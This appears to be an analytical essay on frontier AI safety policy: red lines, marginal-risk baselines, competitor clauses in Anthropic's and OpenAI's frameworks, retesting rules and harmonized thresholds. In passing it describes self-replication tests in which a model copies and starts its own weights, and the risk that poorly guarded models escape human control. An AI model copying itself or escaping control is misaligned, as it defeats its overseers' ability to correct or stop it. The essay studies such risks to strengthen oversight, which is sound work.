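*Smokey, This is not ’Nam* argues that AI has already crossed most plausible red lines, limits that people once agreed AI must never pass. According to the essay, when a dangerous ability arrives, people argue about definitions while companies carry on. For example, an online debate about whether leading models had crossed the red line of self-replication quickly turned to what counted as replication, and people stopped discussing what anyone should now do.

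Suppose a model is told to copy its weights to another folder on a computer its testers have provided and then start the copy, and it does. It has literally replicated itself. But people who feared self-replication mostly meant a system that could find its own computers and keep itself running without human help. The word "self-replication" covers both cases, so each side can claim that the agreed definition supports it. Listing the abilities separately would have prevented much of the argument: copying the weights, obtaining a computer, paying for it, and surviving an attempt to shut the system down.

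The essay overstates its case when it says models are now far past the threshold. As evidence, it quotes Anthropic's statement about the saturated tests for Opus 4.6, but saturated tests don't show that a model has crossed it.

Some disputes that seem to be about definitions are also about facts, and a clearer red line wouldn't settle them. In the comments, the essay's author says that equipment for making chemical weapons costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which small terrorist groups could easily afford. Another commenter replies that equipment at that price would make only enough for research or an assassination, and notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent $30 million on its plant in the early 1990s.

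Courts also spend much of their time deciding what counts as theft or negligence, and the laws still work because a judge eventually rules. AI companies have no equivalent of that judge. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how OpenAI responded to the charge that it had not followed its own framework. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before a release.

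Some thresholds hold. For example, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold although its published evidence didn't strictly meet the wording. The essay's examples are thresholds that failed, so we can't infer from them how often thresholds hold.

The author and one commenter also disagree about whether to keep drawing lines. The author thinks that each line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful, and would draw new ones only with political enforcement behind them. The commenter, whose earlier post on red lines the essay cites, compares this to abolishing criminal law because murders still happen. Both agree that enforcement matters most. The author's claim that ignored lines weaken later ones is itself a slippery-slope argument. Evidence that people react less strongly each time a line is crossed would support it.

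### The slope in the other direction

Volokh and Schauer both recognise that a slope can be slippery in either direction. A company that withholds a model because of weak evidence that it is dangerous may have to explain why it releases the next one when the evidence against that model is just as weak. If it can't, it may withhold that model too, and eventually deprive people of useful models that were never dangerous.

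Governments can set such precedents too. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. The Center for AI Safety expects government involvement to become the norm. People who want more oversight will welcome this, but it also gives anyone who fears political control of AI a slippery-slope argument.

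Fear of a slippery slope can lead people to block a good first step because they don't trust others to stop there, a problem Volokh calls the "slippery slope inefficiency." A company might refuse a useful two-week delay because it expects critics to demand six months next time. It could reduce that risk by announcing when the delay will end and what evidence would justify extending it.

Refusing to release models can also damage a company's credibility. Suppose a company holds back every model that has at least a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the chance is exactly 10 per cent each time, nine out of ten of the models it holds back will be harmless, and the first five will all be harmless about 59 per cent of the time. The policy may still be right if a dangerous release would do great harm. But once other companies have released similar models without harm, as happened with GPT-2,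 the refusals will look like false alarms. The company can protect its credibility by publishing its estimate beforehand. Five harmless outcomes are hardly surprising given a stated one-in-ten chance of danger, but they would badly damage the company's credibility if it had simply called all five models dangerous.

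## What should each new model be compared with?

Whether a release looks like a small step depends on what people compare it with. Developers measure a new model's risk against a baseline, and they compare its abilities with those of an earlier model to decide whether to repeat their full tests. In both cases, they can keep the point of comparison fixed or replace it with every release. If they replace it every time, small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

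### Before modern AI, or after the last release?

Companies find it hard to estimate a model's total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies therefore increasingly look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

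*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed point of comparison: a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. The paper found that developers' safety frameworks are inconsistent about which kind they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe enough on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

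Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent before a series of 20 releases, and each release multiplies that chance by 1.1.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance | Added by the latest model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.19 |
| 13 | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 6.7% | 0.61 |

A company that compares each of 20 models with the one before it finds each time that the risk has risen by only a tenth, yet the final risk is 6.7 times the starting risk. If the company had compared each model with the world before the series, and refused to let the risk double, it would have released seven models and held back the eighth.

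Stating increases in absolute terms helps, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. A 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the twentieth model adds six times as much risk as the first, even though each model increases the risk by one tenth. A company that refused any increase above 0.3 percentage points would refuse the thirteenth model. But absolute figures don't solve the problem, because twenty releases that each added 0.25 points would all pass this test and together raise the chance from 1 to 6 per cent.

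*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk grow exponentially, as it does in the table. It objects most strongly to developers who publish a model's weights and justify the release by comparing the model with their own previous one. It calls this a slippery slope, and each release does make the next one easier to justify.

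### What would holding the model back prevent?

There is still a good argument for the moving baseline. If the company in the example withholds only the twentieth model, the yearly chance falls from 6.7 per cent to 6.1, not back to 1, because the other 19 models are still in use. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withholding the twentieth may prevent almost nothing, and the people who would have used it lose the benefits.

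*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with published weights. A model that offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk, whereas one that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. The framework also describes limits of this approach. Most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with the alternatives, and a comparison on the day of release misses what happens later, when users retrain the model and weaken its protections. The framework gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak it.

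Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline shows how much more dangerous the world has become since a certain date, while comparing it with a moving baseline shows how much holding back this particular model would help. A board deciding on a release needs the second figure, because there is little point in holding back a model if that wouldn't reduce the risk. But a company can be right that its own release adds little risk even when the total is already intolerable, and unless someone tracks the total, nobody will notice when it has become too high.

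A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gives an example in which one developer adds little to a large total risk. Three developers are each trying to build a superintelligent AI. The chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent with two developers and 89.28 per cent with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. These figures are consistent with each developer having an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, and a 90 per cent chance of disaster if at least one succeeds. The commenter concludes that most of the risk came from the first developer.

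The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is sound. However, the three developers are identical, so each can regard itself as the third and truthfully say that it adds less than 3 points. Together, these contributions come to less than 9 of the 89 points, and the other 80 still have to be accounted for. The commenter accepts that the calculation ignores that the developers could coordinate, in which case the relevant comparison is between three developers and none. It also ignores that an agreement is harder to keep with more parties.

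*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar difficulty about models that don't exist yet. If a company includes in its baseline the models it expects competitors to release, it may act recklessly partly because it expects them to, and they may reason the same way about the company. The paper also finds it unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models. The case against including them is strong, at least when they run on the company's computers, because a company that says its twentieth model adds little to the nineteenth, which people already have, could also withdraw the nineteenth.

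### When a competitor is less careful

Several companies cite the moving baseline in their frameworks as a reason to lower their safeguards. Williams and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly measured risk relative to competitors' models.

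These provisions became broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. An example was a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. From October 2024 Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks and added one in 2025. Meta built the comparison into its thresholds. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so two equally dangerous models could each keep the other from counting as critical.

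Williams and colleagues argue that to use a competitor clause properly, a company must establish that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Anthropic was unsure whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it is unlikely to be sure about another company's model. Competitors also keep many of their safeguards secret, so a company may wrongly conclude that they don't exist, and it has a commercial incentive to do so.

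Even with perfect information, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if a would-be attacker knows that the competitor's model can help, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from combining it with the company's own. The first two conditions sometimes fail. Someone might use a famous chatbot without knowing that an obscure model would be more helpful, and running a model from its published weights takes equipment and skill. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either does alone.

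The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the number of victims depends on the number of users. If a company's model gives dangerous medical advice that injures one user in a million, and the company has 100 million users, about 100 people are injured. If a competitor with as many users then removes its own protections because the first company never had any, about 100 more people are injured, even though the first model was already on sale. Much the same is true of the risk that a model escapes human control. If one poorly guarded model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two independent models escapes is almost 2 per cent, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

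Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company gives all the others a reason to lower their safeguards at once. In the "boiling frog" version, each company makes changes that add only a little risk, and nobody notices the total. If six companies each make one change that raises the risk by 5 per cent, the total risk rises by about a third. After three such rounds it is 2.4 times the original level, although no company has made a change it considered significant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the same warning about baselines that shift as models improve.

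The brief analyses what the clauses permit rather than cases in which a company has used one, so we can't learn from it how often companies will lower their safeguards this way. But its objections to the reasoning are convincing. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a rival's planes had killed more people. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

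The case for a competitor clause is strongest when a competitor has published the weights of a well-known model that is at least as capable, and the safeguard in question protects only against misuse. Even then, the argument covers only abilities that the published model has. A company can't use a published model's skill at chemistry to justify dropping its own protections against hacking.

The choice of baseline can also determine which dangers a framework covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If existing tools include last year's models, frameworks could stop covering an ability once every leading model has it. According to Williams and colleagues, the forum itself has warned that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

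### Anthropic's rules and OpenAI's

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some dangerous abilities against a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI uses 2021 for its High biological threshold, and Anthropic uses 2023 for its threshold for new weapons. But both companies let themselves consider competitors when they decide what to do about a dangerous model.

If the comparison year is fixed, a 2027 model can't stay below Anthropic's threshold just because a 2026 model could already replace the same weapons experts. This protection is limited because Anthropic gives the year only as an example in a footnote and applies it only to this threshold.

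In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison influenced its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

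If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is sensible, because the marginal risk argument is convenient for Anthropic whether or not it is right. The company may still use it, but has to do so openly and persuade people who don't run the company day to day. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the role was "major", so an executive who wanted to avoid the extra approval could describe it as minor.

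Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as weighing its own risks against those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the argument depends on the word "unavoidably". A company acting alone can't prevent the risks its competitors pose. But Anthropic is asking Congress to slow down every leading developer, and if Congress does, some of the risk Anthropic now treats as given will turn out to have been avoidable.

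An appendix on competitors also contains promises to be more careful. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
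- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will at least match their overall protection, and delay until it does.

Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026, so these promises may soon apply. But neither promise covers the case that worries critics most, in which Anthropic is level with its competitors and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a delay in that case but doesn't promise one. It also says it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

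OpenAI's competitor provision allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information supporting that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework singled out this provision.

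The announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders will at least know that OpenAI has relaxed its requirements. The promise to stay ahead of the other developer could still allow a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stop 40 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 45 per cent and keep this promise. Only the judgment about overall risk would prevent this, and "meaningfully" is as vague as the words in the thresholds. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would add up the effects of several such changes. Anthropic's rule requires approval from more people, but it doesn't require the company to stay ahead of the competitor it is citing.

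### When does a developer have to test again?

A thorough assessment takes weeks, so developers can't repeat it for every update. They need a rule for how much a model must change before they assess it again.

The early rules relied on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's 2024 definition, a model has four times the effective compute of another if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the other would have with four times the training computation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic set the factor at four, and Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) aimed for six.

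The choice of which earlier model to compare with matters more than the size of the increase that triggers new tests. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and the company tests again when a model has four times the effective compute of the model it is compared with.

| New model | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|
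| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 (test again) |

If the company compares each model with the last one it fully tested, it tests again at the fourth step. If it compares each model with its predecessor instead, it never tests again, and after 20 steps the newest model would have more than 3,300 times the effective compute of the last one fully tested. Lowering the testing threshold to a factor of two wouldn't change this, because each model has only 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

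Each new model should be compared with the last one that received a full assessment, as in Anthropic's October 2024 policy. The policy required another full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than that earlier one, meaning that its gain on tests of risky abilities was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. Models below that level needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it.

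The policy also set a time limit, requiring Anthropic to test again once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques had built up, because it had no way to express these gains in effective compute. This limit was important because much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason, which happens after the first, largest stage of training. A time limit also requires new tests however small the steps between models are, even if each step is too small for the tests to detect.

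The limit on the time between tests was originally three months. Anthropic doubled it after finishing one round three days late, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer work. The delay was trivial, and better tests at longer intervals may well be safer than frequent bad ones. But six months is a long time at the pace of 2026. A company that released a model every five weeks would release five between tests.

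### The sixfold buffer

Any rule of this kind leaves gaps between tests in which a model might cross a threshold. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a sixfold safety buffer. The tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model that passed could be scaled up to six times the effective compute and still be below the dangerous level. New tests were due at each fourfold increase, so the buffer left some room for error.

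A company that tests only finished models has less room than it seems, because a single step can jump past the buffer. With steps of 1.5, the fourth model reaches a factor of 5.1, which is still within the buffer. With steps of 1.9, the second model is at 3.6, too low to require a test, and the third is at 6.9, beyond the buffer. To avoid this, the company has to test during training, when the model reaches a factor of four.

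In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It had no technique for confidently predicting how far a model was from the threshold, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk for now, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

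The new policy replaced the figure with informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a failure that outsiders could not have discovered, and it was right to drop a number it couldn't support, since a false sixfold buffer is worse than admitting ignorance. But a buffer is supposed to protect a company when its predictions are poor, so poor predictions are a reason to want a larger one. By August 2026, Anthropic no longer assumed that improvement would be smooth.

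Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't set a multiple of effective compute at which models must be retested. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy doesn't define "significantly". For models that only its staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed.

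A new model has to be compared with all earlier models that Anthropic has analysed, but this may be a weaker test than it sounds. An analysis in a system card counts, and Anthropic normally publishes a system card with each new model. The strongest model already analysed may therefore be the immediate predecessor, so a long series of small steps might never require a separate analysis.

Comparing each new model with its predecessor does no harm if every system card also examines the new model's risks from the beginning. But if a card argues mainly that the model is much like the last one, its analysis depends on the previous model's analysis, and so on back to a model that may be far weaker. Anthropic could prevent this by accepting only analyses that hold up without reference to the predecessor. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem because they must cover all publicly released models,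 though Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

### Similar and modified models in law

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may skip some of the required work, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

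The safety of this shortcut depends on the reference model. The company must have taken that model through the full process of assessing and reducing risk, found its risks acceptable, and sent a report on it to the EU's AI Office, unless the model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. Either way, the company must know the model well, including its architecture, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Few companies know a competitor's closed model that well, so most will have to use their own models or ones with published weights.

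The new model must then do at most negligibly better than the reference model on relevant quick tests, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause serious harm. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. Because it has to compare every new model with the same fully assessed one, it can't use this allowance 20 times in a row to make a sorites argument, in which many small increases are each dismissed even though they add up to a large one.

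The reference point would start to shift again if a model assessed through the shortcut could serve as the next reference. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model should prevent this, as long as the AI Office doesn't accept a shortened assessment as a full one. The exception for models from before July 2025 is less of a concern, because a developer can hardly claim that a leading model of 2026 is no more capable than they were.

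Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether EU law lets companies measure other risks against competitors' models. The Code does appear to allow this for protecting weights, if anyone can download the other model's weights. That is reasonable, since a thief has little reason to steal a model that is no better than a free one.

The European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, treat a model as the same model if its original developer trains it further, and the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. If another company modifies the model, it generally counts as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose five companies modify the model in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using 30 per cent of the original computing power. Together they use one and a half times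 as much as the original developer, but none passes the limit unless regulators add up their contributions. Computing power is also a poor measure of danger, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original amount.

In California, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law counts further training towards the computing power threshold for a frontier model, so a developer can't stay below it by dividing the training into small stages. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, which seems to leave them free to compare each version only with the previous one.

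New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so the same question is likely to arise there when the act takes effect in January 2027. Either state could settle the question by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they published a report on.

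## How can a developer hold a line whose position is uncertain?

A developer that compares every model with the same baseline and tests on schedule will still get some results it can't classify, and will have to act without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold. Some proposed practices account for poor tests or replace vague words with numbers, while others make it matter less which side of the threshold a model is on.

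### Acting before the line

Safety buffers and alert thresholds make a developer act before a model reaches the level the developer believes is dangerous. Under precautionary activation, the developer acts once it can't rule out that the model has reached that level. All three mainly protect against errors in testing. Suppose models become dangerous at a true ability of 100, and test scores scatter around the true ability with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of it. The table shows how often a developer would misjudge a dangerous model (true ability 100) and a harmless one (true ability 80).

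| Developer acts at a score of | Misses the dangerous model | False alarm about the harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 90 | 16% | 16% |
| 80 | 2% | 50% |

Lowering the score at which a developer acts catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the harmless ones. Only a better test reduces both errors. If the scores scattered half as much, a developer that acted at a score of 90 would make each error about 2 per cent of the time.

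The right level at which to act depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose models that have crossed the line are as common as models that haven't, and a missed crossing is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Errors then do less than a tenth as much harm on average if the developer acts at 80 rather than 100. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accordingly recommends a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms.

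The developer also has to choose which figure to compare with the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes using either the best estimate of how much a model helps or the upper end of the confidence interval. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that AI multiplied novices' chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, and the upper end of the interval was 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the models would be below it by the best estimate but above it by the upper end. A developer that hasn't chosen a figure before seeing the results can therefore pick the one that gives the answer it wants. The paper advises running a larger trial when the interval includes the threshold.

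For models with published weights, the same paper suggests a threshold halfway to the ability of human experts. This would be hard to apply to individual tests. On one virology troubleshooting test, experts score about 22 per cent, and GPT-4o already scored about 30 per cent in 2024. A threshold at half the experts' score would have covered models that, as far as anyone could tell, gave amateurs little practical help.

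A buffer moves the vague zone without removing it. Suppose a developer is unsure whether danger begins when a model multiplies an amateur's chance of success by 1.5 or by 2.5. If it decides to act 20 per cent below the dangerous level, the doubtful range becomes 1.2 to 2. A model at 1.3 was clearly below the threshold, but now it is unclear whether it falls inside the buffer. A mistake about that model is likely to do less harm, though.

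Companies can also use up a buffer by making repeated exceptions. The first model to enter it is still some distance from danger, so an exception seems harmless, and the next model is only slightly stronger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic set a warning level of 2 in trials measuring how much its models improve biological protocols. Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so a result of 1.97 doesn't show that the true figure was below 2. Anthropic already applied its stricter safeguards to both models, but a company that relied on this test alone would have had no buffer left.

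An alert threshold gives useful warning only if the next model isn't a large step up and the company is prepared to do more than work faster. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that a company's plan for a model near a threshold has to include refusing to release it. A plan only to finish the safeguards faster doesn't cover what the company will do if they are late.

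Precautionary activation works for borderline cases too, but it can be expensive and delay research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its strongest models in research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these tasks one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI reported that the precaution required substantial engineering work, brought significant costs and delayed its research. Many tasks involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, presumably because the precaution was delaying that research too.

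The practice fails when a company can't afford the safeguards or doesn't know how to build them. The company then has an incentive to decide that it can rule out the danger after all, the same incentive Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old rules.

### A figure for acceptable risk

A developer can also try to make the line more precise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that companies state how much risk is too much. For example, a company could say that the chance of criminals using a system to do a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a risk threshold addresses the link between capability and harm, which capability thresholds leave out, and a number avoids the borderline cases that a word like "significant" creates.

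Other industries work this way. American aviation guidance says failures that prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A common approach requires operators to keep reducing risks between two such limits until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In-between cases therefore get their own rule, though "grossly disproportionate" is also vague.

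A numerical risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see the risk estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. It also lets the company compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it helps most. Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections to such limits.

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, experts have to guess, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A second objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a developer to foresee or be responsible for them all. One reply is that the law already limits which consequences people are responsible for, and regulators could do the same for AI by specifying which harms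 count.

The third objection is that risk thresholds tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody controls the final figure. That would make deliberate manipulation harder, but small biases could still add up. If five assessors each put their stage's probability a fifth too low, the combined probability would be about a third of what it should be.

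People disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits on the yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion across industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues respond that AI companies already implicitly choose an acceptable level of risk whenever they release a model.

They conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies set their capability thresholds. This is reasonable given how poor the estimates are. But if a threshold only informs the decision, a company can exceed it and go ahead anyway, citing other considerations. They mention a better arrangement, in which exceeding the threshold sends the decision to the board or a regulator, possibly with a veto. This would stop the company from ignoring a doubtful estimate without requiring it to trust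 the estimate completely.

### One minimum standard for several companies

In April 2026 GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity and applied the safeguards required at that level. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. Anthropic had written in its earlier policy that the right threshold wasn't yet clear, and it dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February. Although no rule required it to, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public.

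*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses this case to argue for minimum standards that apply to every company and that outsiders can check. For misuse, it starts from expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage a successful attack does. If criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $50 million. If a new model leads to 1,200 attempts and a 6 per cent success rate, the expected harm is $72 million, so the model adds $22 million.

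The method then multiplies this by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 if anyone can use the model over the internet and less than 1 if only vetted users can. It can exceed 1 for published weights, which people can copy and strip of safeguards. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one form of release but not another.

The paper estimates that making a model as capable as Mythos Preview publicly available would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime, which would total $500 billion without AI. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release gives. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra itself failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, before classifiers and monitoring caught any. The two percentages measure different things, but they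 suggest that the 1.5 per cent target would be hard to meet.

Many of the inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The $500 billion baseline could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other figures rise and fall with it. The calculation also ignores what defenders gain from AI. Almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and similar mass crimes, where defenders may benefit most. But even if their gains cancelled out all of that harm and the baseline were only $100 billion, the model would still add more than $3 billion in harm. On the paper's assumptions, public release is clearly over the limit, while vetted access could fall on either side of it.

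The $1 billion limit comes from California's law, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, whereas the paper adds up many small crimes over a year. The limit is also only 0.2 per cent of the baseline, which is far too small to see in crime statistics, so nobody could confirm afterwards that a company had stayed within it. The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor should measure, such as how often jailbreaks succeed and how often identity checks let the wrong people through.

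The paper can't propose a working limit for biology. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. If a model raises the chance at the planning stage from 50 per cent to 100, the overall chance only doubles, and better plans can't raise it further. The later practical stages still hold most attackers back, although some can be passed in more than one way and new laboratory tools are making them easier. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no data to check their estimates against. No available test combines coverage of every stage with independent validation and still separates strong models from weak ones.

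For cyberattacks, the paper's minimum standard is a tripwire set off by a single completed network attack, regardless of the dollar figures. Testers have to fix both the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, because a model that always fails with the standard budget might succeed with a bigger one.

The paper also requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. This doesn't work, because with the type of interval it specifies, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. If the rule instead required the lower end to be above 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would still have set off the tripwire, but GPT-5.5 would not have. The paper would then have to justify the choice of 5 per cent, which its rule was meant to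 avoid.

### When is AI research going too fast?

The automation of AI research has no typical victim or attack, so the paper measures the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress for a year, which adds one extra year of progress. OpenAI's fivefold rate adds the same amount if it lasts three months, because fifteen months of progress then happen in three.

The paper treats the version of the line that requires the more advanced AI as a minimum that all the companies could accept. A developer crosses the line when its rate of progress since a model at least three months older is at least five times the baseline rate. Progress is measured by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a similar index, and the baseline rate comes from a fixed period such as 2024. If the baseline rose along with recent progress, the test might never detect steady acceleration.

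When releases are frequent, it is important to compare each new model with several earlier ones. If a company released a model every six weeks and compared each one only with its predecessor, the gap would never reach three months, so the company could never cross the line, however fast its models were improving.

Dropping the three-month minimum would make the rule erratic. If each score can be wrong by a point, the difference between two scores can be wrong by two. For models six weeks apart, that is an error of about 17 points a year, slightly more than the baseline rate in the paper's example. For models three months apart, the error is 8 points a year. The paper's rule therefore compares each model with the most recent one that is at least three months older.

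It applies the rule to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. The baseline rate, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year.

| Mythos Preview compared with | Gain in points | Days between releases | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 54 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 44 | 2.7 |

Opus 4.6 is too recent, so the second row applies, and Mythos Preview is well below the line. The line is very high, because at this baseline rate a company would have to gain about 20 points in three months to reach it. By comparison, the record on Epoch AI's version of the index rose by about 35 points in the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

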